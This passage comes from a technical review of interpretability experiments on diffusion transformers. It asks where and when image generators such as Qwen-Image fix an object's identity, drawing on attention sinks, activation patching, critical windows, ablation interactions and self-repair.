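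By block 11, the template tokens would be giving the image tokens information that the image tokens already had. This could still help keep different regions of the picture consistent, since every region can attend to the same five tokens. But the template tokens would then be a backup or a way of distributing information, rather than the place where the object's identity is stored.

*TexTailor* provides an independent check on the middle blocks, where setting Qwen-Image's text vectors to zero, including those of the template tokens, mostly did little harm. If the zeros carried over into the next block, they erased everything the template tokens held, and the rest of the network had to work from the image tokens. In that case, it is unlikely that the middle of the network stored the object only in the template tokens.

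The check has two weaknesses. If the experiment restored the original text after each block, it removed the template tokens' contribution to only one block, which is a much milder test. The scores would also have dropped if an object went missing, but they did not distinguish this from other changes to the picture. The check would be worth repeating with only the five template tokens set to their averages for several middle blocks in a row, and with missing apples counted separately.

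### What pruning heads adds

Li and colleagues also used their results to speed up Qwen-Image. They silenced the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, but only during the last 80% of denoising steps, because the early steps are more sensitive. Silencing 360 heads removed 20% of the computation in the joint-attention layers. They recommend silencing only 216, because picture quality falls faster than the GenEval score.

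To compare different kinds of head, they silenced 288 at a time. HPSv3 is a newer version of the HPS-v2 preference model.

| Heads silenced | GenEval | Fall in GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | | 9.56 |
| 288 that attend most to the prompt | 75.5 | 0.6 | 9.29 |
| 288 that attend most to the template | 69.6 | 6.5 | 8.03 |
| 288 at random | 51.3 | 24.8 | 4.86 |

Heads that attend to the template clearly matter more than heads that attend to the prompt, and Li and colleagues take this as support for their account. But silencing random heads did almost four times as much damage as silencing 288 of the heads that attend most strongly to the template. If those heads were essential for maintaining objects, silencing them should have done severe damage.

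A random set of that size would include about a fifth of the heads that keep the image coherent, which probably explains much of the damage. A more informative control would draw random heads from those not needed for coherence and count missing objects separately from GenEval's other errors.

The timing also limits what the experiment can show. In a 50-step sampler, the heads would work normally for the first ten steps, and by then the latent already contains much of the picture. The small effect of silencing the prompt-reading heads shows that the model can mostly do without them after that point, but it doesn't rule out that the model needs them earlier. This is compatible with the copying experiment, where replacing the same heads at a step that starts from pure noise could make the apple disappear.

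Silencing a head removes everything it does, and a head that attends strongly to the template may also move information between image tokens. The fall of 6.5 points could come from losing either function. Setting only the template tokens' value vectors to their averages in those 288 heads would separate the two.

### FLUX.2, Krea-2-Turbo and later studies

Li and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on two other models that use chat-style encoders. FLUX.2 keeps its entire template, which adds 33 tokens. Krea-2-Turbo uses the same template as Qwen-Image but does not have separate weights for text and image tokens. These are the results for GenEval prompts:

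| Model | Template tokens | Attention to template | Attention to prompt | Template's lead per token | Sites where template leads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 5 | 19% | 4.6% | 6.4 times | 89% |
| FLUX.2 | 33 | 22% | 1.6% | 3.3 times | 99.8% |
| Krea-2-Turbo | 5 | 11% | 5.3% | 3.1 times | 77% |

Template tokens are therefore major attention sinks in all three models, although the token that receives the most attention differs. It is usually the final line break in Krea-2-Turbo and often the word "that", from the system message, in FLUX.2. Within the Qwen-Image family, the pattern also appears in the distilled model and in an image-editing model, where a template token receives 194 times as much attention as a token of the reference image.

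Copying heads between runs also gave similar results in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo. These checks make it less likely that the findings are specific to Qwen-Image. But they repeat the attention measurements and the head copying, which are the study's weakest evidence about what the template tokens hold. Attention weights do not show what information moves, and copying heads also copies image-token activations. Li and colleagues report the masks and the separate copying of template tokens only for Qwen-Image.

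FLUX.2 would be a particularly good model for those tests. Its system message comes before the user's prompt and its encoder reads from left to right, so a word in the system message, such as "that", cannot contain any information about an apple when it enters the transformer. If the word's vector later differed between an apple run and a banana run, the transformer must have added the difference. Copying only the system tokens between runs could then show whether that difference affects the picture.

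Nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the study by early December 2026, and the papers that cite it mostly address different questions. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their own diffusion transformers on captions divided by fixed headings. The headings and separators became attention sinks, receiving more than 20 times as much attention as an average token, which supports the idea that fixed formatting tends to attract attention. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* had already noted unusually long vectors at some text tokens in large text-to-image models and suggested that they might act as registers.

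Zhang and colleagues then trained a version with a gate that can scale down what each attention layer adds, which greatly reduced the sinks. It scored 0.7862 on GenEval, compared with 0.7861 for the ordinary version, so a model trained this way evidently doesn't need strong sinks to draw the right objects. But a model trained without the gate may rely on them, so this result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' claim about Qwen-Image.

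*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers*, a study by a different group, has the closest comparison to the pruning experiment. It removed 50 heads from another model, Z-Image. GenEval fell by 3.2 points when the removed heads had the most concentrated attention, by 2.2 when they were chosen at random, and by 1.9 when they had the least concentrated attention. Heads with strong sinks therefore mattered slightly more than random ones in Z-Image, whereas random heads mattered far more than template-reading ones in Qwen-Image. The experiments differ in the number of heads, the ranking and the denoising steps, so this is not a failed replication, but Qwen-Image's pruning results may not hold for other models.

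### Reading, writing, carrying or drawing?

Carrying is the only one of the four roles that the template tokens plausibly play. They apparently do not need to read the prompt, because the image still shows an apple when they cannot attend to the prompt's words. There is no evidence that they draw the object's shape or texture. If they wrote the object's identity, inserting their activations from the banana run should have made the image tokens specific to a banana, but it did not.

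The evidence that the template tokens carry the apple's identity is that disturbing them in early blocks makes the apple disappear. This shows that the network needs the tokens to be in a suitable state, but not that this state encodes an apple. The DINO registers seemed indispensable when researchers set them to zero, yet registers from another picture worked just as well. Qwen-Image's template tokens are not as interchangeable, since replacing them with those from a banana run disrupted the picture, but the mismatch may involve something other than the fruit.

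Template tokens can carry information only within a denoising step, because the network recomputes its activations at every step. Li and colleagues write that register heads hold the object's identity throughout denoising, so the template tokens would have to get the apple's identity from the image tokens again at each step.

One more donor run could show whether the template tokens' state is specific to the object. An experimenter would generate an apple from different starting noise and copy that run's template activations into the original apple run, then do the same with a banana run that used the same new noise. If the apple still appeared after the first replacement but not after the second, the template tokens would contain something specific to apples. If it disappeared both times, their state would have to match the particular picture being generated, and the disappearance would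 be weak evidence about where the apple's identity is stored.

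## At which denoising step and depth is the object decided?

A component can matter at one denoising step and do nothing useful at another, as may be true of the prompt-reading heads in Qwen-Image. In Wang and colleagues' toy generator, the head that supplies shapes becomes active only at about steps 4 to 8 of 14. A claim about where an object is maintained therefore needs to include both a block and a step.

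In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied how the prompt's influence changes over the four denoising steps of FLUX.1-schnell. They approximated the feed-forward networks in the model's first 16 blocks with transcoders, which are wider networks with only a few interpretable units active at a time. This let them calculate how much of a unit's input came from the prompt and how much from the noisy image. The balance shifted from the prompt towards the image as denoising went on. These calculations explain single units, not whole pictures, but they give a reason to expect prompt-reading heads to lose influence as the picture forms.

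### Changing the prompt partway through

The simplest test of timing changes the prompt partway through generation, without intervening on the network's internals. The experimenter uses the prompt "An apple" for the first s steps, then switches to "A banana" for the rest. If a banana comes out, the remaining steps were enough to turn the partly formed apple into a banana. If an apple comes out, the first s steps had fixed the fruit too firmly for the new prompt to change it. Repeating this for every s shows when switching the prompt no longer changes the fruit.

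*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) made switches like this between two objects, using the same noise throughout. When the two prompts produced dissimilar images, an early switch almost entirely overwrote the first object, and a late one left too little of the second. The best step for a blend depended heavily on the pair, so a result for one pair may not hold for another.

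*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) divided denoising into three intervals. It used the prompt "Two balls on the street" in the first, replaced "balls" with "pyramids" or "mugs" in the second, and used a word for a texture in its place in the third. The images showed pyramids or mugs where the balls would have been, with the texture from the third interval. Layout had settled in the first interval, but the kind of object could still change in the second.

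The most thorough measurements come from Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They started with a neutral prompt, such as a park, and switched during denoising to a prompt that added something, such as an animal. They tried every step as the switching point in five models, with about 800 descriptions and 100 noise samples for each. A vision-language model then checked whether the addition was in the picture. They discarded noise samples that produced the addition from the neutral prompt alone, as when a landscape prompt gives mountains, which it often does.

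Style, weather and colour had to enter early, a person's age or gender could enter around the middle, and accessories could enter later. For accessories, the latest switch that worked half the time came 54% of the way through denoising in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59% in SDXL and 47% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev generally fixed these attributes earlier than the other models. Both are rectified-flow models, trained to predict a direction from noise towards image. PixArt-α is also a transformer but behaved more like the older U-Nets, so the transformer probably doesn't explain the difference. However, these percentages count denoising steps, and the models remove different amounts of noise at each step.

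SDXL could add animals to an outdoor scene at a later denoising step than to an indoor one, and it had to add a horse to a living room earlier than a cat. The last step at which an object can be added therefore depends on what the partly denoised image can plausibly become, as well as on the object.

Removing an object by switching back to the neutral prompt stopped working considerably earlier than adding one. Görgün and colleagues suggest that starting with the object in the prompt primes the model towards it. It may also matter that "a living room" does not rule out a cat, whereas "a banana" rules out an apple. Replacing "An apple" with an empty prompt could therefore make the apple seem fixed long before a switch to "A banana" would stop working.

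A switch should also replace the whole encoded prompt, not only the vector for the object's name. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end-of-text vectors of "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", and the object in the picture matched the swapped-in vectors rather than the words in the prompt.

A way to estimate the timing with less compute is to look at what the network predicts at each step. In a rectified-flow model, the latent at noise fraction t is (1 − t) times the clean latent plus t times the noise, and the network predicts v, the noise minus the clean latent. Subtracting t · v from the current latent gives a one-step estimate of the finished image. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, used CLIP similarity to measure how well these estimates matched the prompt. Similarity rose steeply and then levelled off, with the bend at 11% of the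 way through denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2.

In a 50-step run of Qwen-Image-2512, that bend would come at about step 7. It marks when an object becomes recognisable in the guess, which may be well before the switching deadline, after which a new prompt can no longer change the object. Yu and Lu measured only the bend.

### Why the kind of object settles before its details

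In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) gave the name "critical window" to a narrow interval of denoising during which some feature of the final image is determined, and set out to prove that such windows exist. Their bounds apply to data that form several clusters, each with a single peak. *Blink of an eye* (2025) develops a simpler theory and works through the case of two clusters, which is enough to show the mechanism.

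Suppose that apples form a round cloud of points centred on μ and bananas form one centred on −μ, with equal numbers of each and a spread of 1 in every direction. Adding noise for a time t shrinks both centres by a factor of e^(−t) while the spread stays at 1. For a noisy point x, the log-odds that it came from an apple are

2e^(−t) μ · x.

Let r = e^(−t)‖μ‖ be the distance of each shrunken centre from the middle. For a point that came from an apple, the log-odds of apple over banana have mean 2r² and standard deviation 2r. When r is 0.3, they are about 0.2 ± 0.6, so the point could almost as easily become a banana. When r is 3, they are about 18 ± 6, and the fruit is practically certain. The change happens around r = 1, or t = ln‖μ‖. Going from r = 0.3 to r = 3 takes ln 10, or about 2.3 units of time, however far apart the clusters are.

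Denoising runs from large t to zero. If apples and bananas have ‖μ‖ = 20, their window lies around t = 3.0, and if two kinds of stem have ‖μ‖ = 2, theirs lies around t = 0.7. The sampler therefore settles the fruit before the stem. Clusters are farther apart when the difference between them changes more of the picture. Colour is hardly the essence of an object, but it covers a large area, so a difference in colour puts clusters far apart. This fits Görgün and colleagues' finding that colour had to enter early.

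Sclocchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, reached the same order by a different argument. They treated an image as a tree in which the class determines large parts and those determine smaller ones. Because many small parts carry evidence about the class, it can be identified from them together at a noise level that hides any one of them. When they added noise to images and then removed it, the class usually survived up to a threshold noise level and changed abruptly beyond it, while low-level features changed gradually. An image that had changed class could still contain small pieces of the original.

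Physicists call an abrupt change like this a phase transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) locates it at 60% to 70% of the full noising time, using 344 starting images with 128 runs each. Changes in distant parts of the picture were most strongly linked at that point, as expected if the whole object were being replaced.

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, tested the order on single images. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, generated 320 images with no class specified. Khilar paused each one at 12 noise levels and restarted it 12 times from each pause with fresh noise, for 46,080 restarts in total. A class counted as settled at the first noise level where at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome, provided the same held at every lower level. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at a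 median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class settled later, at 1.1.

The order in which pairs of classes settle is more reliable than the estimates of when they settle. Depending on how strict the rule for counting a pair as settled was, the level for vehicle-animal pairs ranged from 2.2 to 5.3, but these pairs always settled before pairs of animals. Khilar also tried a method that needs less computation, based on a classifier's scores for noisy images. It ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, but rescaling the scores changed the estimated times by a median factor of 4.5. This sensitivity is a good reason to be cautious about the exact position of the bend in Yu and Lu's curves.

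Khilar's model had no prompt, so the noise had to decide the class. With a prompt, the class is known from the start, and the theory needs one more term:

log-odds of apple = 2e^(−t) μ · x + ln [p(apple | prompt) / p(banana | prompt)].

If the prompt changes to one that favours a banana by 999 to 1, the second term is −6.9. A typical half-made apple outweighs it once 2r² exceeds 6.9, at r = 1.9, so the new prompt determines the object only if the switch happens before then. This toy calculation also explains why switching the prompt can still change the object after an apple is first recognisable. Stronger guidance should push the deadline for switching later still.

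### Two copies of one transformer

None of this says which blocks are involved. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, looked for both coordinates in DiT-XL/2, the 28-block class-label model that Peebles and Xie introduced. They generated two pictures side by side from related but different noise and let each copy attend to the other's tokens. Each attention layer's output became

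(own output + g · output from the other copy) / (1 + g),

where g sets the strength of the link. After a chosen number of the 100 denoising steps, they cut the link and let each copy finish with its own random noise. An image-recognition network then measured how alike the two pictures were.

The longer the copies stayed linked, the more alike they became. The midpoint of the rise came at step 63.6 with a weak link (g = 0.1) and step 44.2 with a full one (g = 1). This trend is uncertain because there were only 32 noise samples and the 95% intervals overlap (50.0 to 96.6 and 35.6 to 58.8). The difference between coarse and fine structure was clearer. With moderate or strong links, blurred versions of the pictures became similar about 39 to 41 steps before their fine details did. Albrychiewicz and colleagues call this kind of delay a synchronization gap.

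However, both copies always had the same class label, so the experiment measures when two images of the same class settle into the same composition. It supports the general order from coarse to fine but doesn't show when an image becomes, for example, an apple rather than a banana.

For depth, they compared the residual streams of the two copies after every block. They took the directions in which the copies differed most at the first step and those in which they differed least, and calculated how much of each difference remained later. For direction k, block l and step s, the remaining share is

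λ(k, l, s) = ‖V(s, l) r(k)‖² / ‖V(0, l) r(k)‖²,

where each row of V holds the difference for one noise sample and r(k) is the direction. With no link between the copies, the two groups had similar values through most of the network and separated sharply in about the last five blocks. In roughly blocks 16 to 22, their order was reversed and the results varied a lot between noise samples.

The evidence is too weak to support Albrychiewicz and colleagues' conclusion that what the model draws is determined in the final blocks. They measured where two kinds of difference become distinguishable, but the last blocks also have to convert the residual stream into a noise prediction, which could rearrange those differences even if the object was determined earlier. The experiment linked the copies in every block at once, so it did not test whether any particular depth mattered. Linking them only in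 the last five blocks, and then only in five early ones, would test this directly.

### A scan of every block and every step

The most complete patching experiment across both denoising step and depth used 3D shapes rather than pictures. *Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer et al., 2026) studied WaLa, a diffusion transformer that reconstructs a surface from scattered points on it. Given 400 points on a sphere, WaLa normally produces a sphere, but rearranging the points slightly can make it produce more than a hundred disconnected fragments. Counting the pieces gives a simple, objective score.

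WaLa has 32 blocks and uses 8 denoising steps. Plattner and colleagues saved 19 activations per block at each step from a run that produced a sphere, then copied them one at a time into a run whose shape would otherwise break up. They did this for three noise samples, with 32 × 8 × 19 = 4,864 restoring patches per sample. A patch succeeded if it produced a single connected surface.

Of the 256 combinations of block and step, only 8 contained an activation inside the block that rescued the shape. In one of them, block 4 at the first step (counting blocks from 0), the successful activation was the output of cross-attention, the layer that reads the points. Patches to the residual stream, by contrast, succeeded over long stretches of the network. At the first step, the pattern was:

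| Blocks | One activation inside the block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | No rescue | No rescue |
| 3 | No rescue | Rescue only on leaving the block |
| 4 | Rescue by the cross-attention output | Rescue on entering or leaving |
| 5 to 31 | No rescue | Rescue on entering or leaving |

Patching can distinguish a block that writes the decisive information from later blocks that only carry it. Restoring the writing block's own contribution should rescue the object. In the later blocks, restoring the residual stream should still rescue it, but restoring what a single block adds should not. Blocks 5 to 31 fit the carrying pattern exactly, with none of 459 different patches inside them rescuing the object. If many blocks each wrote a little, residual-stream patches should become effective gradually, and no single block's contribution should stand out.

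The rescue at block 4 was also specific. In the bad run, Plattner and colleagues removed only the 20 directions in which the cross-attention output differed most from the good run. This restored the sphere for all 100 noise samples. None of the 3,200 control runs, which included random noise, uniform shrinking and changes in other directions, restored it. Most of those controls changed the activation by the same total amount, so the size of the change does not explain the rescue.

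Zeroing the whole output would have been a poor substitute for this test. It also gave a connected surface in WaLa, where 31 other cross-attention layers can still read the points. In a second model with only eight such layers, zeroing the corresponding output reduced successes from 25 to 8 out of 100.

Blocks other than block 4 also matter. Restoring the stream as it enters block 4 rescues the sphere, even though block 4 then reads the bad points. Either a good enough stream from the earlier blocks or a good contribution from block 4 added to a bad stream is enough to rescue the sphere, which resembles the toy circuit where either of two components is enough. Another intervention, which suppresses the weaker components of an activation, worked at block 4, on block 3's cross-attention and on block 0's feed-forward network.

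The reverse scan is consistent with this reading. When Plattner and colleagues copied the bad cross-attention output at block 4 into a good run, the sphere survived, but copying the bad residual stream from the output of block 4 damaged the shape. They therefore describe the cross-attention output as a way to influence the failure, not a sufficient cause of it. The other steps still used the good points, which may also have helped the run recover.

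### What the scan adds about time

Applying the patch at block 4 in only the first of eight steps was enough to produce a sphere, even though the network received the bad points at the other seven. Patches to the residual stream at block 4 worked through the sixth step and failed at the last two.

The rescues after the first step are less informative about where the network writes the shape, because by then the copied activations also reflect a half-finished sphere. Those rescues also gave slightly worse shapes, with an average distance from a perfect sphere of 0.098, compared with 0.089 for the patch at block 4 in the first step and 0.112 for the broken shape. The other seven combinations with a successful patch inside a block also came after the first step, in the feed-forward networks of the first and last blocks.

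Plattner and colleagues also followed 1,000 runs that started from different noise, using points for which either outcome was possible. After the first step, the latents still formed one group. From the second step on, a statistical test found two groups, one leading to spheres and one to fragments. The decisive write therefore came before the runs separated. This fits the theory of critical windows, in which a small push just before the groups separate can determine which one a run joins. Using the step at which two outcomes first become distinguishable to date their cause can thus place the cause too late.

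An apple prompt and a banana prompt differ much more than two nearly identical sets of points, and a sphere that breaks up has not become another kind of object. This scan is therefore not enough reason to expect a single decisive block in Qwen-Image, though its method should transfer better than its result.

### Information can be readable where it is not used

The DiT-XL/2 study inferred depth by observing activations, while the Meltdown scan changed them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* shows how much the results of these two approaches can differ. It used a 12-layer recognition network trained to count up to ten black shapes on an empty background. Every shape filled whole image patches, so the researchers knew which tokens contained it.

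In the basic experiment, one image had shapes A and B, and another had only A. Copying B's token into the empty position raised the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-shape image had the same effect. A was present in both images, so its token must have picked up some information about the rest of the scene. This information was not an accurate count, because with three shapes in the source image and one in the target, copying a single token raised the answer only to 2.

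The network computes its answer from a separate summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from this token more than 90% of the time, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. The researchers suggest that attention was still adding information from the image to the summary token, which would have overwritten the copied count. Probes also succeeded on the object tokens in the final layers, but patching those tokens had no effect, presumably because they had already passed on whatever the summary token needed.

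After the last block of a joint-attention image generator, only the image tokens become a noise prediction. A probe might still find "apple" in the text tokens there, but nothing later in that step uses them. A patch to the image tokens in an early block might fail only because later blocks read "apple" from the prompt again, so the failure would not show that the patched tokens lacked information about the fruit.

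### Patching one step or all of them

Later denoising steps can amplify a patch as well as undo it. If a patch at step s changes the resulting latent by a small amount δ(s), the change in the finished latent after N steps is approximately

J(N) · J(N − 1) · … · J(s + 1) · δ(s),

where J(n) describes how step n responds to a small change in its input. Near a critical window, these factors can enlarge a difference until it decides the object. After the window, they tend to pull the latent back towards the object it already shows. For small patches at every step, the total effect is the sum of such terms, one for each step.

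*When Geometry Aligns* (2026) uses a rough sum of this kind to argue that disturbing activations should do more harm in a diffusion transformer than in a network that runs once. But it adds the sizes of the terms, which overstates the total if some of them cancel. The effects of different steps can also overlap. In a toy problem with six classes, Khilar corrected the class proportions during only the noisier part of denoising and got 79% of the full effect. Correcting only the cleaner part got 43%. These add up to 122%, so the full effect can't be split into separate shares for early and late steps.

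The choice of steps therefore changes what a patch from the banana run can establish:

| Steps patched | If a banana appears | If the apple remains |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The later steps kept the change despite the apple prompt | The later steps may have reversed it |
| From step s to the end | The fruit could still change at step s | The apple may already have been fixed |
| From the start to step s | The banana was established by step s | The banana may have needed more steps |
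| Every step | The site can change the fruit at some point | The site is probably not enough for this pair |

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* changed the lettering in a picture by replacing attention keys and values from a chosen step onwards. Starting later, and so patching fewer steps, preserved more of the original picture and also improved the new lettering, up to a point. Letters are small details on an object that the model has already placed, so patches at the earliest steps mostly disturb things the experimenter wants to keep. Those early steps are likely to be the important ones for changing one fruit into another.

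A first scan of Qwen-Image can divide its 60 blocks into ten groups of six and its 50 steps into five groups. This would take 50 patched runs for each prompt pair and noise sample, instead of 3,000 to patch every block at every step. The groups of steps should be shorter at the beginning, since the predicted picture in Qwen-Image-2512 already shows its main content by about step 7. With five equal groups, a single patch would cover the first ten steps, combining those before and just after that point.

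## What goes wrong when the object is represented across many blocks?

Patching blocks in groups takes less compute than patching them individually and guards against a serious error. If several blocks each add enough information to produce an apple, an experimenter who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

### Two blocks and one apple

Suppose blocks A and B each add one unit of apple-specific content to the image tokens, and no other block adds any. The rest of the network draws an apple if the total reaches a threshold and something else if it doesn't. Either block is enough if the threshold is one unit, but both are necessary if it is two.

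The experimenter can apply corrupting patches to an apple run, or restoring patches to a run that has lost the apple:

| Patch | Is there an apple if either block is enough? | Is there an apple if the network needs both? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A or B alone | Yes | No |
| Corrupt both | No | No |
| Restore A or B alone | Yes | No |
| Restore both | Yes | Yes |

As in the toy circuit in the first section, corrupting one block at a time misses redundant blocks, and restoring one at a time misses blocks that must be restored together. But A and B do the same thing in both columns, and only the threshold differs. In a real generator, the threshold could vary with the noise, so a block might look essential in one picture and irrelevant in the next. It could also vary with the object, which may partly explain why animals were harder to remove from FLUX than celebrities.

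*How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests that components working in parallel, such as a head and its backup, tend to behave as if either were enough. When a head depends on an earlier head's output, the network tends to behave as if it needs both.

### When the damage does not add up

Let D(M) be the damage from removing a set of components M, measured as the fall in an object score. The interaction between A and B is the joint damage minus the separate damages:

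I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B).

If the score is 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 when either block is enough, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when the network needs both. An interaction of zero means the damage from ablating both blocks together equals the sum of the damages from ablating each alone.

Testing pairs can still miss redundancy. If any one of three blocks is enough, removing one or two of them does nothing, and every pair has an interaction of zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard formula that extends the interaction to a set T of any size:

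I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |M|) · D(M), summed over every subset M of T.

For the three blocks, every term is zero except the damage from removing all three, so the three-way interaction is 1.

The interaction value also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the apple survives in 60% of pictures without A and in 60% without B. If the two losses act independently, it survives in 36% without either. The damages are then 40, 40 and 64 percentage points, and the interaction is −16, even though the losses are independent.

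### An object stage that looks idle

In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* (ICML 2026), Li and Wang measured interactions in a small PixArt-style generator with 6 layers and 36 cross-attention heads. They used about 1,000 synthetic prompts that specify one object's position relative to another.

Zeroing a single head, L0H0, lowered spatial accuracy by 48 points, from 84% to about 35%. Zeroing it together with L1H2 lowered accuracy by 64 points. The interaction was 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 15.7. The interaction formula implies that zeroing L1H2 alone caused a drop of only about 7 points, so a search through single heads would underrate it. None of the other heads tested had an interaction above 1.3 points in either direction.

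The result also holds on a different scale. Removing both heads left an accuracy of about 20%, compared with the roughly 32% expected if the two losses acted independently, as in the 60% example. Accuracy could not have fallen much further if guessing succeeds one time in eight, as it does in Wang and colleagues' similar models.

Li and Wang also found that a second stage, spread across Layer 2, helps give each object its colour and shape. Removing this stage alone had almost no effect, but removing it together with Layer 0 damaged colour and shape far more than the separate removals would predict. This effect would not have shown up if they had scored only spatial accuracy.

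The results suggest that the network can do without Layer 2 as long as Layer 0 works, perhaps because both layers take the shape from the prompt. This is the pattern in which either block is enough, and it occurred in a network with only six layers. The word "stage" suggests that shape information has to pass through Layer 2 to reach the picture, but in that case removing Layer 2 alone would ruin the shapes.

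### Would any two disturbances do this?

A positive interaction could also arise because the network tolerates one disturbance but not two, whatever information the two components carry. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* and applied it to image-recognition networks. These networks combine attention layers with "Mamba" layers, which pass information between image tokens differently.

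In the smallest network, removing one of the six attention layers lowered accuracy by 0.49 points on average. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate drops. Across three network sizes and both kinds of layer, the joint drop was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum. As a control, Kousar and Zia added disturbances of the same size in the same places, but shuffled their channels so they no longer matched what the layers had computed. They used the same shuffle for neighbouring layers so that the disturbances could still reinforce one another. The joint drop was then only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum, so most of the excess came from losing what the layers had computed.

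The control gave a different result for pairs of layers. In nine of the 66 possible pairs in the smallest network, disturbing both layers together did significantly more damage than disturbing them separately. Kousar and Zia then applied the shuffled disturbances to the four strongest pairs, and only one pair had clearly more excess damage than its control. In the other three, almost any two disturbances of that size would have produced the same excess.

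Li and Wang's 8.6 points could therefore reflect two disturbances to the same computation rather than shared information, and a size-matched control would help to distinguish these explanations. Removing any one of Qwen-Image's middle blocks does little harm, but the group result suggests that removing several together could do more, because the six attention layers looked almost as harmless one at a time.

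### Later layers can make up for a loss

In the two-block example, B adds the same content whether or not A is present. In real networks, later layers can change their output after an ablation and partly make up for what was removed, which is called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They calculated how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the word the model was about to predict. Across 1,209 factual prompts, removing a layer usually lowered the score by less than that amount. The drop should have been at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the removed layer's output.

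After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers also normally lower the leading word's score, and they lowered it less once the score had fallen. At middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the drop in the score.

McGrath and colleagues found such backups in a model trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training. Researchers had suspected that dropout causes these backups, but a generator trained without it could have them too.

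Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as

repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair occurred in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

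Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little smaller, so normalisation amplifies what remains. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 points of it, and the smaller stream causes the rest to be multiplied by 1.02. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so removing the head lowers the score by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Diffusion transformers also normalise their tokens, so I expect some similar repair in them.

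Gong and colleagues show that self-repair can hide a component's contribution. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, three heads normally supply the right name. Removing all three changed the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

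They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement on the intact network, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. Gradient-based searches can therefore miss it, as single ablations do.

To solve this, they measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, with and without the three main heads in place, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when those three are missing. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

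### Is it a backup or a counterweight?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that apparent self-repair comes from opposition that was already present before the ablation. Some components regularly counteract an earlier signal. When an experimenter removes that signal, the counteraction disappears too, so the component appears to compensate for the loss.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name-completion task to two such components, attention heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict. Other heads contributed little in normal runs and more after the ablation, as genuine backups would.

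To tell a counterweight from a component that switches on, Ahmad and colleagues changed the earlier signal gradually. They used language models that had to judge whether a statement was true, and paired each true statement with a false one. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 leaves a chosen neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. They propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

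E(λ) = own + γ · λ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neuron and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight.

For example, a hypothetical counterweight with an own contribution of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5 contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 in the intact network, so it counts against the right answer. It contributes +0.2 at λ = 0 and +0.7 at λ = −1. An experimenter who saw only −0.3 and +0.7 might think the counterweight had reversed its effect to repair the damage.

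In four language models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that many compensating components respond gradually, but the other three heads might work differently.

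The two accounts may also be more similar than they seem. If a counterweight's own contribution is 0.5 and its slope is −0.5, it contributes zero in the intact network and 0.5 at λ = 0, so it would appear dormant in tests of the intact network.

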